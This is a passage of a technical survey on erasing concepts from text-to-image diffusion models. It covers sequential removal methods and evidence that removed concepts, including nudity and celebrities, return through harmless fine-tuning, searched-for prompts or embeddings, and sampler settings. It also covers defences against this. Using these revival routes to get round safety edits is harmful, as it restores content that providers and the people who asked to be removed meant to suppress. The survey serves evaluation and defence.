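None of these three remedies protected concepts of the target's own kind as well as they protected other concepts. After the removal of a style, for example, objects survived better than other styles did. Gradient projection is meant to protect the target's neighbours. A language model lists related concepts to keep, and the program retains those whose text embeddings are close enough to the target's. Before each update to $W_K$ or $W_V$, it removes the part of the gradient that would affect them:

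$$g' = \left(I - C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}\right)g$$

The columns of $C$ are the embeddings of the related concepts, and $g$ is the gradient for one row of the matrix. Each row turns an embedding into one number of a key or value. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, Van Gogh's is $(1, 0)$, Monet's is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the gradient is $(2, 0)$.

1. A training step of 0.1 against this gradient would change Van Gogh's output by $0.1\times2 = 0.2$ and Monet's by $0.1\times2\times0.6 = 0.12$.
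2. Monet's embedding has length 1, so the part of the gradient that points along it is $1.2\times(0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96)$.
3. Subtracting this part leaves $g' = (1.28, -0.96)$.
4. A step of 0.1 now changes Van Gogh's output by 0.128. Monet's doesn't change, because $1.28\times0.6 - 0.96\times0.8 = 0$.

The removal now takes longer, because the row has to move by 0.25 instead of 0.2 to change Van Gogh's output by the original 0.2. The row also has to move in a new direction, which changes the output for a concept with the embedding $(0, 1)$ by 0.15. Without the projection, that output would not have changed. The projection therefore protects the listed concepts partly by shifting changes onto unlisted ones. The closer a listed concept is to the target, the less of the gradient remains, so a synonym on the list could block the removal almost completely.

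The protection is also less exact in practice than in the formula. A word's embedding depends on the rest of the prompt, so the embedding of Monet's name in an unusual sentence may fall outside the protected directions. Some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale each component of the gradient separately, which can bring back part of its overlap with those directions.

In both of Lee and colleagues' sequences, projection was best at preserving concepts of the same kind as the target. When the targets were objects, merging and selective fine-tuning preserved styles slightly better than projection. Combining projection with another remedy improved the results further, and they recommend starting with projection and selective fine-tuning together. This combination also worked best in a sequence of six celebrities. When they used ESD to remove concepts from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion,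 merging outperformed projection, and combining the two worked better still.

### Distillation from an earlier copy

Distillation preserves the model's behaviour without restricting its weights. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, makes predictions for prompts that should keep working, and training moves the edited model's predictions towards the teacher's.

CCRT, the method of Han and colleagues, combines this with ESD's negative guidance. It starts each request from the latest model but uses the original model as the teacher. Random prompts preserved only some subjects, so CCRT searches for the subjects that the edit has damaged most.

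1. The program starts with the class names of ImageNet and measures how far the edited model's predictions for each name differ from the original's. It keeps the ten names with the largest differences.
2. It combines pairs of names. Two related names give their common parent category, and two unrelated names, such as "cat" and "shark", form a joint entry.
3. GPT-4 replaces some names with synonyms and suggests new ones. The program again keeps the entries with the largest differences and repeats the process.
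4. A language model turns the final entries into prompts for distillation.

Han and colleagues removed the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Cézanne in turn. After the fourth removal, GPT-4 rated the target style as absent from 91.8% of CCRT's pictures, compared with 15.9% for SPM and 7.7% for MACE. With a trained classifier, the figures were 81.8%, 37.3% and 42.3%, respectively. CCRT did much better than the other methods in both evaluations, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain because the two evaluations differ so much on MACE.

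Eleven people also ranked pictures from the original model, ESD and CCRT, with 1 as the best rank. After four removals, ESD ranked slightly better than CCRT for removal, with an average of 1.31 against 1.70. CCRT ranked much better for fit to the prompt, with 1.78 against 2.96, so it kept more of the model's abilities.

In another test, Han and colleagues removed eroticism and then violence. The share of pictures without eroticism rose from 39% to 95% after the first removal and to 99% after the second, so the second edit did not undo the first. These sequences had only two and four requests, too few to show how well CCRT handles a long series.

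The choice of teacher matters more as requests accumulate. The original model can't pass on damage from earlier edits, but it can still generate every removed concept, and training may bring one back if a distillation prompt evokes it. The previous model has already lost the earlier targets, but distilling from it preserves any damage from those edits.

*Sculpting Memory* (2025) distils from the previous model and uses a dynamic mask, recalculated during training, to limit which weights can change. Lee and colleagues found that the method initially performed much better than Concept Ablation but still collapsed after twelve requests. Adding their remedies improved its retention, and gradient projection helped most.

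### Nearby replacements and nearby replay

George and colleagues designed their method, Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning (LACU), to protect the target's neighbours. It distils from the previous model and penalises the squared size of each update. To find the neighbours, it measures how differently that model denoises the same images for two prompts $a$ and $b$:

$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_k,a,t_k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,b,t_k)\rVert^2$$

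Here $x_1$ to $x_K$ are random noisy latents and $t_1$ to $t_K$ their step numbers. LACU uses the distance for two decisions:

- **Replacement:** a language model writes ten alternatives for each of 100 target prompts, leaving out the target but keeping the scene. Training uses the alternative with the smallest distance. For example, a prompt for an Apple logo on a laptop becomes one for a technology company's logo, while a sliced apple becomes a sliced red fruit.
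- **Replay:** the language model also lists related concepts. LACU replays the ten with the smallest distances, along with some general prompts.

George and colleagues removed ten concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.5 in five orders. The concepts included Pikachu, Brad Pitt, Van Gogh's style and bananas. They used a vision-language model to judge the pictures. Their comparison also includes DUGE, the method from *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025), which they say mainly protects the model's abilities globally. The table gives the average percentages after all ten removals.

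| Method | Target absent | Related concepts drawn correctly | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACU | 90 | 72 | 87 |
| DUGE | 74 | 62 | 73 |
| Gradient projection | 83 | 61 | 71 |
| Sculpting Memory | 73 | 58 | 67 |
| Concept Ablation | 90 | 34 | 34 |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 99 | 15 | 23 |
| ESD-x | 96 | 9 | 8 |

DUGE and Sculpting Memory preserved much more than Concept Ablation, partly because they removed less. LACU removed as much as Concept Ablation and kept accuracy on unrelated concepts close to the original model's 89%. Adaptive Guided Erasure, which also searches for a suitable anchor, removed nearly everything it was asked to but lost most of the model's other abilities, so a well-chosen anchor doesn't prevent collapse on its own.

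Replay contributed more to LACU's result than the penalty did. The model drew 39% of related concepts correctly without replay, 61% without the penalty, and 74% with both (in a separate run from the one in the table). Replay also mattered more than a penalty on the weights in Heng and Soh's experiment with airplanes.

Choosing replacements and neighbours by the distance worked better than choosing them by CLIP similarity, which preserved 61% of related concepts, or using a single fixed anchor, which preserved 41%. Both alternatives changed the replacements and the replayed concepts together, so the experiment can't show which choice mattered more.

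Choosing the nearest alternative is also risky because it favours disguised synonyms of the concept being removed. For example, a model may well draw an apple when the prompt asks for a sliced red fruit. Generating a few pictures from the chosen replacements before training would reveal this problem. George and colleagues found styles harder to remove than objects and people, because many concepts share stylistic features. Each request took about an hour on three H100 GPUs.

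### CEASE, a direct calculation with two constraints

CEASE (Continual Erasure via Adaptive Subspace Editing) is Wu and colleagues' improved version of SPEED. It calculates each edit $\alpha\beta^{\top}$ directly and adds two constraints, one for each source of interference they identified. One constraint applies to the trigger $\beta$ and the other to the output direction $\alpha$.

CEASE's anchor constraint requires the edit to have no effect on the embedding of the shared anchor $c$, such as "person", so that $\beta^{\top}c = 0$. Like Lee and colleagues' gradient projection, the constraint determines which embeddings the edit affects, but it protects the concept that replaces every target rather than the target's neighbours.

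The history constraint in CEASE applies to $\alpha$. CEASE sums all past edits and finds the main directions in which they change the output. If the past edits already affect the current target substantially, CEASE removes those directions from the new edit. For example, if past edits mostly push along $(1, 0)$ and the new edit would push along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the projected edit pushes along $(0, 0.8)$. The new edit then no longer adds to the earlier changes, but it also loses part of the push meant to remove the target.

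CEASE takes about 13 seconds per request on one H100, and the edit itself takes about 2% longer than SPEED's. It stores only the sum of past edits, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of requests.

Wu and colleagues tested CEASE on the sequence of 100 celebrities in which UCE and Concept Ablation had collapsed. They ran all the methods themselves. The last two columns are again for images generated from everyday captions.

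| Method | Removed celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0 | 70.6 | 26.52 | 0.0 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 26.24 | 46.2 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0 | 0.3 | 25.26 | 47.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.26 | 50.7 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.15 | 303.9 |

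CEASE removed nearly all the targets and kept 65.9% of the retained celebrities recognisable, close to the original 70.6%. However, the test favours CEASE and SPEED over Concept Ablation, because both receive a list of concepts to preserve that includes the celebrities tested, while Concept Ablation receives no list. The everyday captions are a fairer comparison because no method protects them by name. On these, CEASE's FID of 46.2 is only slightly better than the 47.5 of Sculpting Memory and the 50.7 of Concept Ablation.

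CEASE also did well at removing 100 objects and characters. The targets remained recognisable in 11.8% of pictures, down from 80.2%, and the retained concepts in 71.0%, down from 78.6%. For styles, CEASE had an FID of 50.3 on everyday captions, 73% lower than SPEED's 188.8. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reduction relative to the strongest earlier method, but Sculpting Memory had a lower FID than CEASE, at 42.5, although it changed the retained styles far more.

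The results also depend on the model. CEASE performed about as well on Stable Diffusion v1.5 as on v1.4, but SPEED did better than CEASE on v2.1. On that model, SPEED left 12.2% of the removed celebrities recognisable and kept 72.0% of the others, while CEASE left 34.2% recognisable and kept 69.6%. Wu and colleagues did not test FLUX or sequences of more than 100 requests.

### Why gradient projection did well in one test and failed in another

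Lee and colleagues found gradient projection to be one of the best remedies they tested, but when Wu and colleagues tested it, none of the celebrities the model was meant to retain were still recognisable. George and colleagues' test supports the favourable result for short sequences, since projection had roughly doubled Concept Ablation's retention after ten requests.

The length of the sequence probably explains much of the difference. When George and colleagues tested projection, accuracy on unrelated concepts fell from 85% after one request to 78% after five and 71% after ten. At that rate, it would reach zero after about 55 requests. The real decline may not be linear, but the figures show that a method can look good after ten requests and still fail before the hundredth.

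The projection also protects only the listed neighbours. As the example with Van Gogh and Monet shows, an update that avoids changing one concept may have to change another more. Small effects on an unlisted concept may not matter after twelve edits but could matter after a hundred.

The choice of anchor may have made this worse. Lee and colleagues found that different removals with the same anchor produce highly similar weight changes, and similar changes add up faster than unrelated ones. Repeating the anchor "person", which causes interference in direct calculations, could therefore also cause it in fine-tuning.

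Training settings are another likely cause. Wu and colleagues trained gradient projection for 2,000 steps per celebrity, or 200,000 in all, but Concept Ablation for only 100 steps per celebrity. Projection used a lower learning rate, so the difference in training was smaller than the difference in steps. Still, the edited model's FID was six times as high with projection as without it, which is hard to attribute to the projection alone. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, training stopped as soon as each removal succeeded, and Concept Ablation removed six styles in 2,100 steps in total. Stopping early in this way might have prevented much of the damage in the longer celebrity sequence.

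The choice of model and measure explains less. Projection also left no more than 0.1% of the retained celebrities recognisable on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1. Naming a celebrity is harder than choosing among known styles, which was the task of Lee and colleagues' classifier, but an FID above 300 on everyday captions shows that the pictures were ruined in any case. A useful follow-up would run Concept Ablation with and without projection, using the same stopping rule, and compare the results at several points between 12 and 100 requests.

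### Selective Amnesia on long sequences

None of these comparisons includes Selective Amnesia. Wu and colleagues credit it as the first method to treat concept removal as a continual-learning problem, but don't test it. The computation it requires may be one reason. 100 removals would take almost five and a half years at the speed Moon and colleagues measured on one A6000 GPU.

LACU keeps parts of Selective Amnesia's design, combining replay with a penalty on changing the weights. Its penalty is simpler because it needs no Fisher values, and its replay concentrates on the target's neighbours, whereas Selective Amnesia replays pictures from a broad sample of prompts. LACU's results suggest that the general approach can work for ten requests, but they don't show that Selective Amnesia would, especially since it damaged many other concepts after a single removal.

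### Removing individual training images in sequence

A request may also concern one picture instead of a concept. If someone asks a provider to delete a photograph of their dog, that photograph should no longer influence the model, but the model should still be able to draw dogs. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this data unlearning.

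Later edits can weaken earlier deletions. In an experiment with a face generator, Jeong and colleagues found that later edits could make the model's reconstruction of the first deleted face more like the original picture again. Their method therefore discourages later edits from reversing earlier ones.

For each deletion, the program stores a few noisy versions of the picture and records how the denoiser's predictions for them changed. If the change was $d$ and the prediction after the deletion was $y$, a later prediction $\hat\epsilon$ has the margin

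$$m = \frac{(\hat\epsilon-y)^{\top}d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

If the margin $m$ is negative, the prediction has moved back towards its old value, and training adds a penalty of $m^2$. A positive margin adds no penalty. Suppose a deletion moved a prediction from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$. If a later edit moves it to $(1.5, 1)$, the margin is −0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. If the edit moves it to $(2.5, 1)$, the penalty is zero. The model can therefore change in any way that doesn't undo the deletion.

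Jeong and colleagues removed 48 memorised images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one after another. They judged success as Alberti and colleagues had, by the absence of copies and by image quality. Their method succeeded for 98.6% of the images. ReTrack, the method it builds on, succeeded for 91.7%, or about three fewer images, and Alberti and colleagues' method, SISS, succeeded for 87.5%. A variant that penalised every change in the stored predictions succeeded for only 92.4%, which supports penalising reversals alone.

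On the face generator, the advantage was less clear. After 50 deletions, the average similarity to the deleted faces was 0.397, compared with 0.411 for ReTrack, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. In another experiment, the average similarity after 100 deletions was 0.465, compared with 0.503 for ReTrack.

The memory doesn't grow with the number of requests, because the program keeps only a few representative records. But each record contains noisy versions of a deleted picture, and a version with little noise could still show the person in it. An operator who has to delete a private photograph should therefore check what these records reveal.

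### Batching, restarting or editing in sequence

An operator with several requests can collect them and remove the concepts together, start again from the original model for each new request, or keep editing the latest model.

Handling requests in batches reduces the number of edits and doesn't necessarily require more training. In the experiment where Lee and colleagues stopped training once removal succeeded, removing six styles together took 2,100 steps, the same total as removing them one by one, and caused less drift. But the first person to ask has to wait for the rest of the batch, and the model can still draw the concept in the meantime. Batching therefore suits requests that arrive close together or are not urgent.

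Restarting prevents damage from one edit being carried into the next. It also makes it easy to withdraw a request, for example when an artist decides to license their style. However, it requires a list of past removals, which may include the names of people who wanted to be forgotten. Fine-tuning also takes longer. In the same experiment, restarting at each of the six requests would have taken 5,600 steps in total. Merging separately edited models needs only one new edit per request, but some concepts may remain after the averaging.

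Restarting is so quick with direct calculations such as UCE that it should be tested first, unless the list is too long for a single calculation. Wu and colleagues' tables don't include results for SPEED when it removes the same 100 celebrities together from the original model. If SPEED performs as well as CEASE when it removes them together, an operator has little reason to edit in sequence.

Editing in sequence gives the fastest response when fine-tuning is necessary or when the full list is too long for one calculation. LACU has the best published balance across ten mixed requests and takes about an hour per request. CEASE has the best balance across 100 requests of one kind on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but the operator has to specify what to preserve. In both cases, the method's developers ran the comparison.

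An operator could also combine these options by editing the latest model for urgent requests and rebuilding from the original at regular intervals. This limits both the waiting time and the number of accumulated edits. The best interval would depend on the model and the method, so the operator could test all previously removed concepts and a fixed set of retained concepts after every edit, and rebuild as soon as either result falls below a chosen limit.

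## Whether a removed concept stays removed

A removed concept can return in three ways. A user may type an indirect or unusual prompt that produces it, either by chance or after searching for one. A developer may fine-tune the edited model on harmless pictures and accidentally restore the concept. Or someone who has the model's weights may deliberately train the concept back in.

Kumari and colleagues conceded in 2023 that an unusual prompt or deliberate retraining could bring a concept back. Harmless fine-tuning alone turned out to be enough to do so, though their discussion of limitations doesn't mention it. Later removals can have a similar effect, which Jeong and colleagues found in 2026 when removing single training images.

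### Return after harmless fine-tuning

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, removed concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the edited models on other material of the same general kind. They did not choose this material to undo the removal. After removing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. They ran the same test on three objects (automobiles, ships and birds), Iron Man, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm.

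The table shows the percentage of pictures in which automatic judges found the removed concept, before and after fine-tuning, for five of the edited models. All five are versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
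| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff gives the clearest result, because it had removed the objects almost completely and they came back almost completely. Some other results provide little evidence about return, because SalUn had never really removed the objects and UCE had left most of the unsafe content in place. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest return for MACE in all four tasks, but their figures show a slight fall for objects.

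A removed concept can return after a little further training. After MACE removed ten celebrities from a model, 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 samples were enough for the model to generate some of them again. With ESD, concepts returned more strongly when more of them had been removed, but the other six methods did not show this pattern.

Concepts removed with UCE returned least. When Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned a UCE model through a low-rank adapter, nothing returned, and when they fine-tuned all its weights, very little did. They suspect this is because UCE maps the target's name directly to a broader concept in the cross-attention layers. They also found that a removed object can appear in response to a prompt for something else, which a test that only prompts for the removed concept would miss. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and a related method, SDD. For example, a model edited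 with MACE and then fine-tuned drew an automobile when prompted for an airplane.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, found the same instability in a test that covers both Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia. They fine-tuned each edited model on ten further concepts in turn, with 50 pictures per concept and eight passes over each set. When the removed concept was the golf ball, these ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. Stable Diffusion 3 generated the pictures from prompts that did not mention golf balls, and a classifier filtered out any that showed one.

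The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the removed concept, before and after fine-tuning. The original model's rate is in brackets. A dash means the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports no result.

| Method | Golf ball (98) | Brad Pitt (68) | Lionel Messi (71) | Nudity (95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 63 → 96 | – | 24 → 44 | – |
| Selective Amnesia | – | 6 → 33 | – | 64 → 94 |
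| ESD | 0 → 54 | 3 → 54 | 8 → 55 | 24 → 73 |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 4 → 33 | 28 → 38 | 16 → 70 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 4 → 24 | 24 → 36 | – |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | – | – | 0 → 61 |

Concept Ablation had not removed the golf ball in the first place, and in the same study it left Van Gogh's style in 96% of pictures, so only its results on people are much use for judging whether a removed concept returns. For Messi, fine-tuning restored a little under half of what had been removed. Selective Amnesia did no better on Brad Pitt. Its penalty and replay preserve the model's other abilities during removal, but they don't prevent the concept from returning afterwards.

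Nudity came back most readily, even in the model edited with Receler, where golf balls had been hard to bring back. For MACE, the rate at which the classifier detected nudity rose from 16% to 70%, but the 70% may be too high, because the CLIP score rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, far below the original model's 0.32.

### Why other pictures can revive it

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simplified denoiser, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a matrix $W$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that represent the removed concept, and suppose that the removal was perfect, so that $PW = 0$. They prove that when someone fine-tunes this model on other pictures, the part of the gradient in the concept's directions has a length of at least

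$$2\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the concept's directions and those of the fine-tuning gradients. The reason is that training adds noise in every direction, including the concept's. A denoiser with $PW=0$ predicts no noise there, which is an error, and fine-tuning corrects it.

The proof does not support their conclusion that some return is inevitable whenever there is any overlap. The quantity $\gamma$ is the *smallest* overlap between the concept and any fine-tuning direction, so if even one direction is at right angles to the concept, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Even if these weights change, the concept may not return. If the new pictures contain nothing in the concept's directions, the best prediction is that everything in those directions is noise, so the model learns to remove all of it.

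The analysis explains why the weights move, but not why they move back towards a particular face. Perhaps removal damages the target's neighbours through weights they share with it, and training on the neighbours repairs those weights for the target too. That would fit the results for ESD, which damages neighbours a good deal, but nobody has tested it in these experiments.

### Deleted, or cut off from its name

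If a removed face returns after harmless fine-tuning, that is strong evidence that the model had kept it. In one example, MACE removed Jennifer Aniston, and fine-tuning on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities brought her face back, even though those pictures can't have taught the model what she looks like.

Deliberate retraining is harder to interpret. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used brief fine-tuning to revive concepts removed with ESD and UCE, with high visual fidelity, and concluded that such edits often change only surface behaviour. But when the training pictures show the concept itself, the model may be learning it again from those pictures, since a diffusion model can learn a new subject from a few examples. A fair comparison needs a second model that never saw the concept, trained on the same pictures for the same number of steps. If the edited model learns to produce the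 concept much sooner, the difference measures what the removal left behind.

An edit can pass one test without having deleted the concept, as the results for UCE show. In tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, UCE's removals of celebrities and objects survived harmless fine-tuning almost unchanged. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, however, harmless fine-tuning raised Brad Pitt's rate from 4% to 24%, and *Erased or Dormant?* could revive what UCE had removed.

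Lu and colleagues, in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, looked for leftover knowledge in several other ways. They removed ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and measured how often a classifier found the concept again. In the table, "raised loss" means simply training the model to do worse at the target, and STEREO trains the model against prompts found by search. All figures are percentages.

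| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Raised loss | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the concept's name | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Searched-for text embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Searched-for prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Picture begun by the original model | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Extra noise during generation | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
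| Unrelated concepts drawn correctly | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 52.2 | 52.8 |

All six methods worked when tested only with the concept's name. But models edited with UCE or either version of ESD still drew the concept for many inputs that didn't depend on its name, which suggests that the edits had mostly cut the link between the name and the concept. In the fourth test, the original model ran the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. Models edited with RECE or STEREO had resisted prompts found by search, but they still completed a good share of these images as the removed concept.

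A user could bring a removed concept back by changing an ordinary setting. Edited models almost never drew the concept when the usual sampler, the program that carries out the denoising steps, added no fresh noise along the way. With a standard sampler that does add noise, the concept appeared in 13% of pictures for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. These rates may be somewhat high, because Lu and colleagues kept the best of several attempts in their test with extra noise and may have done so here too.

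Raising the loss appears to actually delete the concept, but the resulting model also drew only about half of the unrelated concepts correctly. It may have lost the target in particular or become worse at drawing in general. Here too, the right comparison would be a model trained without the concept, which would show how low these rates can go in a model that otherwise works normally.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the target as the edits grew stronger. Models edited by raising the loss tended to settle on one nearby concept, while those edited with ESD produced varied images. The researchers interpret a consistent replacement as a sign that the concept was destroyed, but acknowledge that a model that merely avoids the concept can sometimes behave the same way. This test would be useless for Concept Ablation, which is designed to replace the target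 with the same anchor every time.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) finds that in networks that end in a classifier, many removals seem to work mainly because the last-layer features no longer line up with the classifier. Image generators are built differently, but testing them raises the same problem, because the output can change while much of what produces it stays in place.

### Training against searched-for prompts

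The most direct defence is to look for prompts that still work during the removal and train on those as well. This is adversarial training, and its general form is

$$\min_{\theta'}\left[\max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{N}(c^*)} L_{\text{removal}}(\theta',c) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(c^*)$ is a set of inputs that might evoke the target $c^*$. The inner maximum picks the input for which the removal currently works worst. The outer minimum changes the weights so that the removal works on that input too, while the second term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves other concepts. AdvUnlearn and RACE apply different forms of adversarial training to concept erasure. STEREO first searches for prompts that bring the target back, then fine-tunes the model to resist them while trying to keep its other abilities.

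In the tests by Lu and colleagues, embeddings found by search recovered the concept in 6.3% of pictures with STEREO and 71.2% with UCE. But STEREO did worse on unrelated concepts, with an accuracy of 52.8% compared with 75.0% for UCE, and a CLIP score of 29.0 compared with 31.2. AdvUnlearn has a comparable drawback, since it badly damaged similar artists' styles in the tests by Amara and colleagues.

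RECE seems to offer a better trade-off, with 7.2% recovery by searched-for prompts and 71.7% accuracy on unrelated concepts, but its robustness is narrow. Searched-for embeddings still recovered the target in 58.2% of pictures. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that searched-for prompts succeeded against RECE in 64.8% of cases when the removed concept was nudity. Robustness measured on golf balls and painters is therefore a poor guide to robustness on harmful content.

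Adversarial training can't guarantee that a concept stays removed. It protects against the inputs its search reached, but a better search may reach others. It also doesn't reliably protect against later training. For example, nudity returned when a model treated with Receler was trained further.

### Making relearning costly

Meta-Unlearning, the method of Gao and colleagues, addresses the person who holds the weights. It adds a second objective to an existing removal method. During the removal, the program repeatedly simulates an attempt to train the target back in, and then adjusts the starting weights so that the attempt goes badly. If $\theta$ stands for the weights to be published and $\theta^{FT}$ for the weights after the simulated attempt, the program minimises

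$$-L(\theta^{FT}; D_{FT}) - \zeta\left[L(\theta^{FT}; D_r) - L(\theta; D_r)\right]$$

where $L$ is the ordinary diffusion loss, $D_{FT}$ the pictures of the target used in the attempt, and $D_r$ pictures of concepts to keep. The first part rewards weights from which the model still draws the target badly after the attempt. The second part, with strength $\zeta$, rewards weights from which the attempt damages the concepts to keep. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. They reason that a model relearns nudity easily because it still knows related things such as skin, so the attempt should spoil those too.

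For one small training step of size $\tau$, the change in the loss on the kept concepts is roughly

$$-\tau\,g_{FT}^{\top}g_r$$

where $g_{FT}$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the loss on the target and on the kept concepts. Suppose that $g_{FT} = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 0.1$. If $g_r = (0.5, 0.5)$, a step that relearns the target also lowers the loss on the kept concepts by 0.05, so both improve together. If Meta-Unlearning has turned $g_r$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$, the same step raises that loss by 0.05.

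Gao and colleagues tested six removal methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with and without this addition. The table shows the percentage of pictures with nudity for three of them, before further training and after 300 steps on harmful or harmless pictures. The original model produced nudity in 97.2% of pictures and had an FID of 16.7 on everyday captions.

| Removal | Before | After harmful pictures | After harmless pictures | FID before |
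|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3 | 34.5 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| ESD-u with Meta-Unlearning | 0.0 | 26.1 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.8 | 17.6 |
| UCE with Meta-Unlearning | 1.4 | 25.4 | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 | 22.5 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| RECE with Meta-Unlearning | 4.2 | 13.4 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

Image quality declined little. Across all six methods, the FID rose by at most 1.6 points, and in two cases it fell. Meta-Unlearning also gives useful protection against harmless fine-tuning, as nudity stayed below 8% in every version that used it.

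Meta-Unlearning gives a modest gain against deliberate retraining, and part of that gain comes from removing more of the concept at the start. With UCE, it lowered the starting level of nudity but did not slow relearning by this measure. Nudity rose by 24 points during harmful training with Meta-Unlearning and by about 20 points without it. With RECE, Meta-Unlearning cut the rise by about half, from 18 points to 9.

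Self-destruction also wore off with further training. After one step of harmful training, the UCE model drew nothing human for the word "woman". Over the next eleven steps it recovered much of its ability to draw women, though the pictures stayed fairly poor. The method simulates only a short attempt at harmful training, so someone can overcome it by training for longer. It also does little against prompts found by search, which still succeeded in 62.7% of cases when Gao and colleagues combined the method with RECE. They report that the model didn't relearn copyrighted characters or painting styles, but their evidence is sample pictures after 100 steps.

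### Where removal still helps

Most of these results require access that ordinary users don't have. Someone who uses an image generator through a website can't retrain it or feed it a specially constructed embedding, and often can't choose the sampler, which leaves only the text prompt. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, prompts with the removed concept's name produced it in at most 4.4% of pictures. A provider can reasonably use removal to stop customers from getting a living artist's style by typing the artist's name.

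The reply is weaker for nudity and violence, which often appear without anyone naming them. It is also weaker when a website lets users upload a picture and have the model fill in part of it, as many do, because the rest of the picture then supplies the context that the removed name would have supplied. When Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture showing the concept, the area filled in by the UCE model had a CLIP score of 26.9 for the concept, not far below the original model's 29.5, while STEREO's score was 22.7.

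A provider can also undo its own removal when it updates a hosted model. For example, fine-tuning for better portraits might bring back a celebrity whom an earlier edit had removed. It is safer to remove concepts after all other training is finished, and to repeat the removal tests after every update. These tests should include prompts for unrelated subjects, because a removed object can appear in the resulting images.

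Once a model's weights are published, removal prevents accidental output only until someone trains the model further, and people often download models to do that. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask, without answering, whether responsibility then lies with the developer who promised a safe model or the user who fine-tuned it on harmless pictures without knowing that the removal had failed. Developers can publish the list of removed concepts and the test prompts so that users can check their own versions, but the list would publicly name people who had asked to be removed.
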